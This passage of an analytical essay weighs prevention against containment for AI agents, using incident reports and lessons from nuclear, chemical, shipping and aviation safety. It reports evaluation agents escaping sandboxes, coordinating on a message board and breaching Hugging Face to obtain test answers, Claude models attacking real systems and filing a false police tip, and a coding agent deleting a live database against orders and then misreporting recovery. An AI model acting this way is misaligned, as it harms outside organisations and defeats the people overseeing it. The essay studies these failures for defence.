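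The risk also depends on how many attacks arrive. If a company's email agent has Astra's 0.21 percent failure rate and receives ten hostile messages a year, each with an independent chance of working, the chance of at least one agent failure that year is about 2 percent. In the invented budget example, a floor at that level justified spending on both prevention and containment. A company that receives a hundred hostile messages has about a 19 percent chance, well into the range where the whole budget went to containment. A further tenfold cut in the model's failure rate would lower that company's chance to about 2 percent. Neither calculation applies to an attacker who keeps revising messages until one works, as Nasr and colleagues' attackers did.

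## Whether containment holds for one agent and for many

A company that receives enough hostile messages will see some agent failures, and its losses then depend on whether its limits on those agents hold. Several developers' limits failed in 2026. A *breach* occurs when an agent's harmful attempt has effects outside the boundary its operator meant to enforce. Containment should be judged by how often attempts become breaches and how much harm follows.

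### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation got past their isolation and entered the systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates of the earlier warnings and of the eventual discovery:

| Date | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unapproved message board, and agents going online without permission | Nobody ended the activity |
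| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network | Staff traced it to an evaluation and decided not to stop the run |
| 5 July | After a shared service crashed, staff found signs of an intruder with administrator rights | Staff rebuilt the service, closed the known holes and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents got back onto the internet | None |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents entered Hugging Face's systems | None |
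| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that somebody had attacked it | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring alert pointed to an evaluation | Staff investigated, and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents had been online for 11 days when the alert came. Hugging Face, the victim, had announced the attack three days earlier, so it noticed the attack before the operator did.

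OpenAI had plenty of warnings. According to its report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know how significant the messages between agents were. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that two employees had told executives months earlier that the tests lacked proper monitoring. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to run as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. Better alarms would not have helped much while the people receiving them were reluctant to stop a run.

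The early July repair kept agents off the internet for less than two days after the rebuilt service came back. This fits Cotra's argument that agents with the same motivations will keep finding new holes.

Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine, saw some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

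Booth describes the immediate consequences as limited, and warns that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. Containment is probably not the reason the consequences were limited. The agents' goal was to get the answers to a test, and they did only what helped them get those answers, although they presumably had enough access to delete a good deal.

The agents took over a workspace belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, but Modal found that they had not compromised its platform or the isolation between customers. That isolation protected Modal's other customers but not Hugging Face, because the agents could still use the workspace to reach other companies.

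OpenAI has since removed the shared service from its research environment and now requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network controls. Its monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, which reverses the presumption of 27 June. By November, the company was monitoring every internal use of a model with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. These changes accompany the new alignment training that OpenAI announced in August.

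There is some evidence that detection has improved. When another OpenAI agent got online in September, the alert took minutes instead of 11 days, but stopping the agent still took hours.

### Breaches at Anthropic

After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic checked its own records and found that Claude models had also broken into real systems. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents, the earliest from January 2026, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misconfiguration, Claude was connected to the open internet, and it treated real organisations' systems as part of the exercise.

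The harm was mostly modest, but not always because of anything Anthropic had done. Willison recounts that in one incident Claude published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. Automated scanners that belonged to neither Anthropic nor its partner got the package removed about an hour after it appeared.

The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately enabled internet access, as was then its standard practice, so there was no network boundary to fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5, running without its usual cyber safeguards, took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, and that these affected real people and organisations. The institute has since changed its practice on internet access.

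Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers milder behaviour on real websites. Claude ran commands on a server it should have left alone, submitted a sensitive form, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

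In the best-known case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police form for tips about unsolved killings, and Claude filled it in as if it might have information. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them.

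*Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Nobody had read the tip, so the delay made no practical difference. If a detective had been following it up, each day could have wasted police time or misled a grieving family.

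Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is hazard removal, since an agent with no connection cannot submit anything to a police website, though it presumably makes tests of web browsing less realistic. The company is also changing its training to make the behaviour less likely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had already attributed the hacking incidents both to a failure of operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

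In several of these cases, a third party's safeguard limited the damage. A company should not count on such safeguards when it decides how much access to give an agent, because it cannot test them and the next website may not have one.

### Deleted data, with and without a copy

A company that lets an agent work on live data similarly depends on its backups, but it can check them in advance. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database, although he had told it to change nothing. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Replit announced that it would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

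The television production reportedly lost months when its agent wiped a finished season, while Lemkin lost some hours. In both cases, an agent with access to live data made an unwanted deletion. The difference was whether a usable copy existed. A copy is usable only if it is recent, the agent could not reach it and somebody can restore it. With one backup a day, a deletion at a random moment destroys 12 hours of work on average and 24 at worst. With a backup every three months, the average loss is about six weeks.

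Lemkin's case also suggests testing the restore procedure before an emergency and never relying on the agent's account of what it has destroyed.

### The breaches that nobody hears about

These cases are a biased sample because the press usually has nothing to report when a sandbox stops an agent or a backup restores a database. News reports also leave out the number of attempted escapes, so readers can't calculate how often sandboxes fail. Ten escapes in a year would mean a failure rate of 10 percent if agents made 100 attempts, but 0.1 percent if they made 10,000.

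Some breaches also go unreported. Booth notes that the new disclosure laws in California and New York apply only to incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI therefore had no legal duty to disclose what its agents had done to Hugging Face. When companies don't report smaller breaches, containment looks better than it is. But cases where containment worked also go unreported, which makes it look worse, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

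Anthropic's search is valuable because the company reported how many test runs it reviewed. It first checked 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have got online, and found six that had led to breaches, about 1 in 23,500. That search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious.

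The rate of four incidents in 481 million transcripts depends on both how often Claude attempted something harmful and how often barriers stopped it. Claude probably had no reason to try anything harmful in most of those transcripts, so the rate could be low even if the barriers were weak. Judging the barriers alone would require counting the attempts that failed.

The worst incidents also come from unusual conditions. Developers switch safeguards off in hacking tests to measure a model's full capabilities. OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the infrastructure around it during such an evaluation, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get. An ordinary company's agent is therefore probably much less likely to attempt an escape than the agents in the July incident, but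 if it does, the company's sandbox may well be weaker than OpenAI's.

### Two barriers and one cause

After the incident, OpenAI concluded that every security aim needs several overlapping, independent controls. If two barriers each fail once in 100 uses and their failures are unrelated, they fail together once in 10,000 uses. If a single cause always defeats both, they fail together about once in 100 uses, so the second barrier adds nothing.

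Real barriers usually lie somewhere in between. Suppose each barrier fails with probability *p*, and a share β of its failures comes from a cause that defeats all the barriers at once. With *n* barriers, the chance that they all fail is roughly

$$P \approx \beta p + \left[(1-\beta)\,p\right]^n$$

The first term is the common cause and the second is bad luck. With *p* = 0.01:

| Share of failures from a common cause | Two barriers all fail | Three barriers all fail |
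|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 1,000 |
| All | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

If a tenth of the failures have a common cause, a third barrier hardly helps. The company should look for the common cause instead of adding another barrier. The operators of the Fukushima nuclear plant learned this when one tsunami flooded several backup generators.

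In the tests behind Anthropic's four incidents, a common cause of this kind weakened two barriers. These were meant to be a closed network and Claude's own reluctance to attack real organisations. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner, the network was left open, and Claude was told there was no internet, which gave it a reason to believe that its targets were not real. The cyber safeguards in released models might have been a third barrier, but they were off for the tests.

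Monitoring can fail for the same reason as the system it monitors. The secrets that OpenAI's agents could read included credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. An intruder with those credentials might be able to interfere with the tool, so one break-in could defeat both the boundary and the monitoring. Nagaraj and Lee find a related limit on adding monitors. If all the monitors share a blind spot, the chance of missing a harmful action is at least the chance that the action falls in that blind spot, however many monitors there are. A company that uses the same model as both agent and monitor should expect some shared blind spots.

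Barriers can also interfere with each other. Willison describes wunderwuzzi's attack on Claude Code, in which Claude sometimes noticed the malicious program and tried to shut it down. In a few runs, the classifier that had allowed the program to start then blocked Claude's command to stop it.

A company can check whether its barriers are independent by asking what single event would disable two of them. The invoice agent had a list of approved payees and a daily cap. If the company manages both in one administration panel, a thief with a stolen password can change both. If the bank enforces the cap instead and the company keeps the list, the thief has to break into two organisations. Having the bank enforce the cap costs little more, and the worst-case loss calculated from the cap then no longer depends on the security of the company's own password.

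### Whether a sandbox is enough

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, mostly evaluates other people's arguments on the question. He sharply criticizes OpenAI's security work, noting, for example, that the July repair left a publicly known flaw unpatched.

Some security engineers think this explains nearly everything. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026) agrees with Khlaaf that the sandbox was badly designed, and points out that browser makers have long assumed attackers will get through their sandboxes. Willison quotes another engineer, Thomas Ptacek, who believes a freely available model from 2025 could have escaped in the same way from most networks.

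Even if they are right, the incident is good evidence about the sandboxes that companies actually build. OpenAI knew it was testing models trained to find security flaws, had more expertise than almost any of its customers, and still got the design wrong. A standard product is not a safe substitute either. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) cites a tester who concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain a model with strong hacking skills.

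Green's most troubling point would apply even if every sandbox held. The agents were in separate sandboxes, but they found a place where they could leave each other instructions, and those instructions changed what the recipients did. If that place were email, Slack or shared documents, and the agents were ordinary people's assistants, the result would have "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs". A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Here a message would spread in a similar way, because each agent that obeyed it would also send it on.

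OpenAI researchers have shown that models will pass on prompt injections that replicate themselves in this way. When Green wrote in September 2026, nobody had seen one outside a laboratory.

A sandbox does not stop an agent from reading a permitted message, treating it as true and sending a permitted reply. Green's argument implies that a good sandbox might be enough for an agent that works alone on trusted material, but cannot be enough for an email agent, which exchanges messages with strangers and, increasingly, with their agents.

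### Many agents on one model

A company with several hundred agents might hope that their failures average out. An insurer relies on this when it covers many houses, because they rarely all burn down in the same year. Nagaraj and Lee simulate how large a financial buffer a company would need per agent to absorb bad outcomes:

| Agents | Buffer per agent | Total buffer |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | $2,245 | $2,245 |
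| 256 agents that fail independently | $153 | About $39,000 |
| 256 agents that share a model | $782 | About $200,000 |

The fall to $153 is close to what statistics predicts for independent losses. The uncertainty in an average of *n* such losses shrinks with the square root of *n*, and $2,245 divided by 16, the square root of 256, is $140. Adding more agents reduces this uncertainty much less when they are built on the same model, because the model is a common cause of failure.

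A rough calculation, which is not Nagaraj and Lee's own, shows how little sharing it takes. Suppose the losses of any two agents have a correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, and the buffer scales with the spread of the average loss. The buffer per agent is then

$$\$2{,}245 \times \sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

A correlation of only about 0.12 reproduces the $782. The second term under the root shrinks as the company adds agents, but the first stays the same. Going from 256 agents to 10,000 would therefore save only about another $10 per agent. The dollar amounts in the simulation are illustrative, so a real company's floor could be much higher or lower.

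Using a second model can lower this floor. If half of the 256 agents ran on another model with unrelated failures, the same formula gives a buffer of about $560 per agent. The actual gain would be smaller, since many attacks, like those in Gray Swan's benchmark, work on more than one model. The company would also have to test and update two models. If the second model failed more often, the average loss would rise even as the buffer fell.

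The comparison with house fires fits even less well when somebody causes the failures on purpose. Nagaraj and Lee point out that an attacker's gain can grow with the number of agents while the cost of developing the attack stays the same. If an attack costs $200,000 to develop and earns $500 from each agent, it loses money against 100 agents but makes a profit of $300,000 against 1,000. A model can therefore become riskier for each user as it becomes more popular, even if the model doesn't change.

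### How one failure causes others

Many agents can fail together in two ways. If they share a model, a common weakness can make them all fail, even if they are never in contact. A failed agent can also cause the next failure, for instance by forwarding a malicious message, and such messages can pass between agents built on different models.

The most important quantity in a chain of failures is the average number of further failures that each one directly causes. For a disease, epidemiologists call this the reproduction number, *R*. If each agent can write to 20 others and each recipient has a 10 percent chance of obeying a malicious message, then *R* = 20 × 0.1 = 2, so one failure leads on average to two more, then four, then eight.

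When *R* is below 1, the chain tends to die out. Starting from one failure, the average total is

$$1 + R + R^2 + R^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

That comes to 2 failures if *R* is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 20 if it is 0.95. If *R* is above 1, only the number of available agents limits the spread. In the simplest model, where agents write to each other at random and *R* is 2, a single failure among 1,000 agents has about an 80 percent chance of setting off a large outbreak, which reaches around 800 of them.

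Segmentation reduces the number of contacts each agent has. If the company lets each agent write to only 5 others instead of 20, *R* falls from 2 to 0.5, and an outbreak that could have reached 800 agents stops at 2 on average. The first failure is as likely as before, so by the usual definition segmentation is pure containment. But it is prevention for every agent further down the chain, because the message never reaches them.

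Better training can have the same effect. If recipients obey 2.5 percent of malicious messages instead of 10 percent, *R* also falls to 0.5, with all 20 contacts in place. This is an extra benefit of making failures rarer, since each improvement in the model makes a first failure less likely and also slows its spread. Small improvements help most when *R* is just under 1, where going from 0.95 to 0.9 halves the average outbreak.

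Nagaraj and Lee add a warning that matches Green's. Agents can affect each other through technical connections, such as shared passwords, and through persuasion. Suppose the technical route has an *R* of 0.8 and the persuasive route 1.2, for a total of 2. A company that cuts every technical connection still has an *R* of 1.2, so outbreaks can still grow. It also has to limit which agents can message each other, or make agents less willing to act on what others tell them.

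The Hugging Face incident involved both kinds of joint failure, and it is hard to tell them apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had used their message board to coordinate an attack lasting several days. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that the investigators counted around 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes using the board and around 700 taking part in the attack.

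Contagion explains the attackers that gave in to another agent's urging. But many of the attackers also shared the same model, the same kind of training and similar tasks that they could not solve honestly, so some would probably have tried to cheat without encouragement. Nobody can work out *R* from the 700 without knowing how many would have joined in anyway. The two explanations also call for different remedies, because closing the message board would have stopped the contagion without changing what the agents were trying to do.

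### Paying to protect somebody else

A company that segments its agents protects its neighbours as well as itself, but it usually pays the whole bill. Nagaraj and Lee show that companies whose agents can infect each other will therefore spend too little on preventing irreversible harm, if each considers only its own losses. (Their term "prevention" includes hard caps and removed permissions.)

In a hypothetical example, a safeguard costs €30,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a serious failure from 2 percent to 1 percent. A failure would cost the company €1 million and its customers and suppliers €4 million. On average, the safeguard saves the company €10,000 a year and the others €40,000. The combined savings are well above the safeguard's price, but a company that considers only its own costs will not buy it.

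The company's decision changes if it has to pay for enough of the harm to others. Liability for half of their losses raises its own saving to €30,000 a year, just enough to cover the safeguard's cost. A large customer could also change the decision by refusing to connect its systems to suppliers that lack the safeguard. These arrangements are harder when the victim has no relationship with the company whose agent failed, as with the Philadelphia police, or when nobody can trace which agent started the chain.

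Nagaraj and Lee see this gap as an argument for regulation. In their model, the gap grows in proportion to how far a company's failures spread. A bakery whose agent orders flour from one supplier has little effect on anyone else, and its own interests may be enough to make it careful. A payment company whose agents exchange messages with thousands of others has much weaker reasons to pay for enough protection, relative to the harm it could cause. A regulator with limited staff could start with companies like the payment company, but it would first need to know whose agents are connected to whose.

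## What other industries chose and why

Regulators have long dealt with other industries whose failures harm their neighbours, including nuclear power, chemicals, shipping and aviation. How these industries divided their efforts between prevention and containment depended largely on whether engineers could put an upper limit on the harm, whether the harm was reversible, and whether the frequency of failures was measurable.

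| Industry and unwanted event | Can engineers bound the harm? | Can anyone undo it? | Can engineers measure the failure rate? | Main approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power: a damaged reactor core | Often, with a strong building | Partly, over decades | For parts, not for meltdowns | Prevention first, with containment behind it |
| Chemicals: a toxic leak | Yes, by holding less | Not deaths | For small leaks, not disasters | Safeguards, and smaller stocks where possible |
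| Ships: a hole in the hull | Up to a design limit | Damage to the ship, but not deaths | Roughly | Compartments and lifeboats |
| Aviation: loss of the aircraft in flight | Seldom | No | For parts, and for large fleets | Prevention through redundancy |
| Levees: a flooded town | Only by limiting what stands behind them | Buildings, but not deaths | Roughly, from river records | Prevention |

### Five levels of defence in a nuclear plant

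A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel can melt and release radioactive material. In a typical water-cooled plant, four barriers stand between that material and the public: the fuel pellets, the metal tubes around them, the cooling circuit and the containment.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets out how to protect those barriers in IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996). If one level of protection fails, the next comes into play:

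| Level | Aim | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults and abnormal operation | Cautious design, good construction and operation |
| 2 | Detect faults and bring the plant back to normal | Control systems and surveillance |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Safety systems such as emergency cooling |
| 4 | Control worse accidents and limit releases | Accident management, protecting the containment |
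| 5 | Limit the harm from a large release | Sheltering, evacuation, food controls |

In nuclear power, too, what counts as prevention depends on the event chosen. The IAEA describes level 4 of defence in depth as a mixture of prevention and mitigation if the event is core damage, but as essentially preventive if the event is an emergency outside the plant. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still uses the five levels.

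Nuclear plants have some of the strongest containment in any industry, yet the IAEA makes preventing accidents the first priority. Engineers know how a plant behaves in normal operation, but its performance generally gets worse when it leaves that state, so measures that act late are less effective and less predictable. The agency also warns that accident management "may not be used to excuse design deficiencies at prior levels". A plant may not keep running without a required safeguard just because it still has the others.

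Independent levels also make safety easier to check. Suppose a plant has one serious fault a year and its operator wants at most one large release in a million years. Nobody could watch a single safeguard long enough to confirm that it fails only once in a million faults. But three independent safeguards that each fail once in 100 faults give the same result, and engineers can estimate a rate of 1 in 100 from a few hundred tests. The IAEA makes this point in general terms, and adds that the reliability of software, common causes of failure and the effects of an organisation's safety culture are hard to quantify.

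Several levels of independent safeguards might not be feasible for some failures, such as a sudden burst of the steel vessel around the reactor core. For these, the agency recommends extra precautions in the choice of materials, inspections and safety margins. So even the nuclear industry relies on prevention alone where it cannot contain a failure.

### Farmer's curve

Many small accidents at a plant can cause the same average harm as a few large ones. In 1967, the British nuclear safety specialist F. R. Farmer proposed treating the large ones more strictly. According to Griesmeyer and Okrent's *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*, he proposed that accidents should cause fewer than 0.01 premature deaths per reactor per year on average. A line on a graph would also set the highest acceptable frequency for each size of release, measured in curies (a unit of radioactivity)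 of iodine-131.

On logarithmic scales the line had a slope of −1.5, which means

$$f_{\max} \propto C^{-1.5}$$

where *C* is the size of the release and $f_{\max}$ is the highest acceptable frequency. A release 100 times larger has to be $100^{1.5}$ = 1,000 times rarer. Its size multiplied by its frequency is then ten times smaller.

With an invented starting point of one release of 1,000 curies per 1,000 reactor-years, the line gives these limits:

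| Size of release | Limit with a slope of −1 | Limit with Farmer's slope of −1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 curies | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 1,000 years |
| 100,000 curies | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1 million years |
| 10 million curies | 1 in 10 million years | 1 in 1 billion years |

A slope of −1 treats accidents with the same average release as equally acceptable, just as multiplying probability by damage does. Later British papers adopted that slope. Neither version accounts for who lives nearby, so a reactor beside a city and one in a desert have the same limit until somebody analyses the site.

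Very low limits are also hard to verify. Griesmeyer and Okrent report that another British author, Bowen, argued in 1975 against setting a lower frequency limit for disasters, because operators might be unable to meet it or to show that they had. Bowen preferred to keep the ordinary limit and demand much greater confidence that a plant met it.

A 1978 Canadian proposal addressed the same doubt by limiting the reliability that designers could claim. Whatever their calculations showed, they could not assume that a special safety system, such as the automatic shutdown or the containment, would fail less than once in 1,000 demands. The limit allowed for errors in the analysis. It also forced designers to consider both prevention and mitigation, because they could not reach a very low risk estimate by relying on one excellent safeguard.

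### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

On 28 March 1979, the main water pumps stopped at a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve opened to relieve pressure and then stuck open, while instruments indicated that it had closed. The operators, not realising that cooling water was escaping, cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports that the containment building stayed intact and held almost all the radioactive material.

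According to the NRC, the roughly 2 million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem above the natural background, compared with 6 millirem from a chest X-ray. Equipment, design and people had all failed, but the building still protected the public. The owner lost its investment because the reactor never ran again, and workers took until 1990 to remove the fuel.

The reactor at Chernobyl had only partial containment. According to the IAEA's later analysis of the accident, separate compartments enclosed different parts of the system, and the one around the core could withstand the steam from about two burst fuel channels. If more burst together, the pressure would lift a 2,000-tonne cover plate and tear open all the remaining channels, turning a somewhat larger accident into a total one.

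A power surge destroyed a reactor at Chernobyl during a test on 26 April 1986. The IAEA concluded that the emergency shutdown may have contributed decisively. Because of a design flaw, inserting the control rods could at first increase the reaction in the lower part of the core. Engineers had discovered this effect at a Lithuanian plant in 1983. The chief designer promised changes but did not make them, apparently because many people believed the dangerous conditions would never occur. Operators could also disable some safety systems by connecting wires to accessible terminals, and the procedures sometimes permitted this.

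Radiation killed 28 workers within four months of the accident, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Chernobyl Nuclear Power Plant Accident*. The authorities moved about 335,000 people over the following years. Doctors detected some 6,000 thyroid cancers among people who had been children or adolescents in the area, and 15 of these patients had died by 2005. Part of the harm may last for generations. Officials closed the land within 30 kilometres of the reactor, and the newest shelter over it is designed to last at least 100 years.

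The US Environmental Protection Agency wrote in *Nuclear Incidents* that a containment building would have greatly reduced the severity of the Chernobyl accident. That is plausible, but Three Mile Island does not prove it, because the building there had to hold the products of a meltdown but did not have to withstand explosions like those that blew the Chernobyl reactor apart.

Fukushima Daiichi in Japan had containment vessels. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the plant's outside power lines and a tsunami then flooded the site. Units 1 to 4 lost their backup generators and direct-current power, according to *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter*. Without power, the operators could not keep the cores cool. Fuel melted in three reactors, and the IAEA's report on the accident records that all three containment vessels were breached.

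Containment depends on cooling, because heat and pressure build up inside it. The flood therefore weakened the last physical barrier as well as the systems that should have prevented a meltdown. The earthquake also exceeded the plant's design assumptions, but the IAEA found no sign that the shaking had damaged the main safety features, which had generous margins for earthquakes and much smaller ones for floods.

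Before the Fukushima accident, the operator had made a trial calculation that produced flood levels similar to those of 2011, but it took no further protective measures while evaluations continued. *Japan Thought Major Nuclear Accident Was ‘Simply Unthinkable’, Says IAEA Fukushima Report* (Dalton, 2015) describes the IAEA's finding that people in the industry widely assumed such an accident could not happen.

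Other plants on the same coast survived. At Fukushima Daini, the operators restored power by changing a cable and had replacement pump motors flown in by helicopter. At Daiichi, Unit 5 survived on power from Unit 6's generator, which the flood had not reached. The agency recommended making the layers more independent and improving mitigation as well as prevention, in recommendations reproduced in SONE's *IAEA Fukushima Report*.

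### A reactor without a containment building

The argument over containment continues. On 4 March 2026, the NRC (2026) authorised a construction permit for TerraPower's Natrium reactor in Wyoming. Cowboy State Daily's *Full Speed Ahead* (2026) calls it the first commercial power reactor to use "functional containment", where the developer relies on a combination of design features to hold radioactive material instead of a conventional containment building.

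There is an engineering case for designing the Natrium reactor without the strong containment building that water-cooled reactors have. Natrium is cooled by liquid sodium at close to atmospheric pressure, so a leak would not produce the burst of steam that such a building has to hold. The building is also expensive.

In *Why Is the US So Anxious to Unlearn the Lessons*, Lyman (2026) of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objects that a physical building protects against accidents nobody yet understands. He points out that sodium can catch fire and that new designs have little operating experience. He also compares the NRC's decision with the Soviet approval of Chernobyl, where the safety analysis left out serious accidents, apparently because reviewers considered them too improbable.

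Lyman's general argument is sound. If engineers leave out a barrier because their analysis finds an accident very unlikely, an error in that analysis can leave the plant with both inadequate prevention and no backup. A separate barrier is worth more when the analysis rests on less experience. The comparison is harsh, though, since the NRC did review the design and Natrium is a very different reactor from Chernobyl's.

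### What a chemical plant does not hold

A chemical company can sometimes reduce the hazard itself. In 1974, a large cloud of flammable vapour escaped from a plant at Flixborough in England and exploded, killing 28 people. The plant held a lot of hot liquid because only a small part of it reacted on each pass and the rest had to go round again. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, concluded that a plant cannot leak material it does not contain.

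Kletz's approach became known as inherently safer design. Engineers first ask whether they can use less of a dangerous substance, replace it with a safer one, or keep it in a less dangerous form, for example colder or more dilute. They then add alarms, valves and other safeguards, all of which can fail.

The disaster at Bhopal in India shows why the quantity of a stored chemical matters. On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a tank at a pesticide plant and reacted with methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid. About 40 tonnes escaped over the city. Thousands of people died and hundreds of thousands were injured.

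The refrigeration system meant to keep the liquid cool was off, the flare meant to burn escaping gas was out of service, and the scrubber meant to neutralise the gas could not cope with the release. People still dispute how the water got in, but the argument for a smaller stock does not depend on the answer. Methyl isocyanate was an intermediate, made only to be turned into something else, so the plant did not have to keep tens of tonnes of it.

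Suppose a plant uses five tonnes of a hazardous substance a day. If it stores eight days' supply, the worst leak is 40 tonnes. If it makes the substance as needed and holds only an hour's supply, the worst leak is about 0.2 tonnes, or about 200 times less. That limit holds whether the cause is a worn valve, a careless worker or a saboteur.

When a plant keeps smaller stocks, a fault in one part soon stops the next part, because there is no reserve to draw on. If the company buys the substance instead of making it, storing less also means more deliveries. Replacing one 40-tonne delivery with 40 one-tonne deliveries makes the worst possible leak from storage smaller, but workers have to connect a hose 40 times, and each connection could leak. The company has to check that it has removed the hazard rather than shifted it to road transport.

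### Titanic's compartments

Shipbuilders accept that a ship may hit something, so they divide the hull with watertight walls, called bulkheads, to keep the ship afloat if a hole floods one or two compartments. This is containment if the incident is defined as a hole in the hull. It worked in 1911, when *Olympic*, *Titanic*'s sister ship, collided with a warship and returned to port with two compartments flooded.

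*Titanic* had 16 compartments and could float with any two adjacent ones flooded, or with the first four. On 14 April 1912, an iceberg damaged the hull near the bow, and water entered at least five compartments. As the bow sank lower, water spilled from one compartment into the next because the bulkheads between them were not high enough. The ship sank in under three hours, and about 1,500 people died.

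The Titanic's designers had planned for a collision at one point, which would open one compartment or two neighbouring ones. Instead, a long scrape along the side damaged many compartments at once. As at Chernobyl, the containment failed abruptly once a limit was passed. Nearly everyone would probably have lived if only four compartments had flooded, but flooding a fifth was enough to sink the ship.

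The Titanic's next layer of protection, its lifeboats, had room for only about half the people on board. After the disaster, governments strengthened both prevention and containment through international rules that required lifeboat space for everyone, better radio watches, and ice patrols.

Higher bulkheads alone were not enough either. The builders altered a third sister ship, *Britannic*, to float with six compartments flooded, but it struck a mine in 1916 and sank in about an hour, partly because people had left portholes open. Lifeboats and a nearby coast helped limit the deaths to about 30 of the more than 1,000 people on board.

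### One failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation uses some containment. A crew can land with one engine out, and an engine's casing has to hold a broken fan blade. But once an airliner breaks up or goes out of control, nobody can do much for the passengers. Regulators therefore concentrate on keeping failures from getting that far.

American and European rules for large airliners require any system failure that would be catastrophic to be "extremely improbable", which regulators take to mean about one in a billion flight hours. The number came from the accident record. Airliners had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do at least as well, and assumed that an aircraft had about 100 different ways to suffer a catastrophic system failure. Sharing the allowance equally among them gives

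$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour}$$

The target therefore applies to each type of failure, not to the whole aircraft, and it leaves out crashes caused by pilots or weather.

No manufacturer could confirm a failure rate of one in a billion flight hours by flying. Showing it with 95 percent confidence would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 2,000 years for a fleet of 500 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. Engineers use redundancy instead. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours and either can do the job, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The same fleet can test each system's failure rate in about ten weeks.

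The rules also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure seems. This protects against errors in the probabilities, much as the Canadian limit on claims did. The rules treat software separately because copies of the same program share the same mistakes. Developers must follow strict rules for specifying, writing and testing software, but they do not have to calculate its failure rate. The strictest rules apply where a mistake could destroy the aircraft.

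The method fails if someone misjudges how severe a failure would be. On Boeing's 737 MAX, flight-control software could repeatedly push the nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing had rated a malfunction as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter it. Crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Regulators then grounded the aircraft worldwide, which removed the hazard until Boeing had changed the design.

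### Whether levees invite people onto the floodplain

A levee is an embankment that keeps a river or the sea off low ground. It prevents floods, but it may also increase how much a flood could destroy. From the 1940s, the American geographer Gilbert White argued that flood protection could encourage people to build on land they would otherwise have thought too dangerous. Researchers call this the levee effect.

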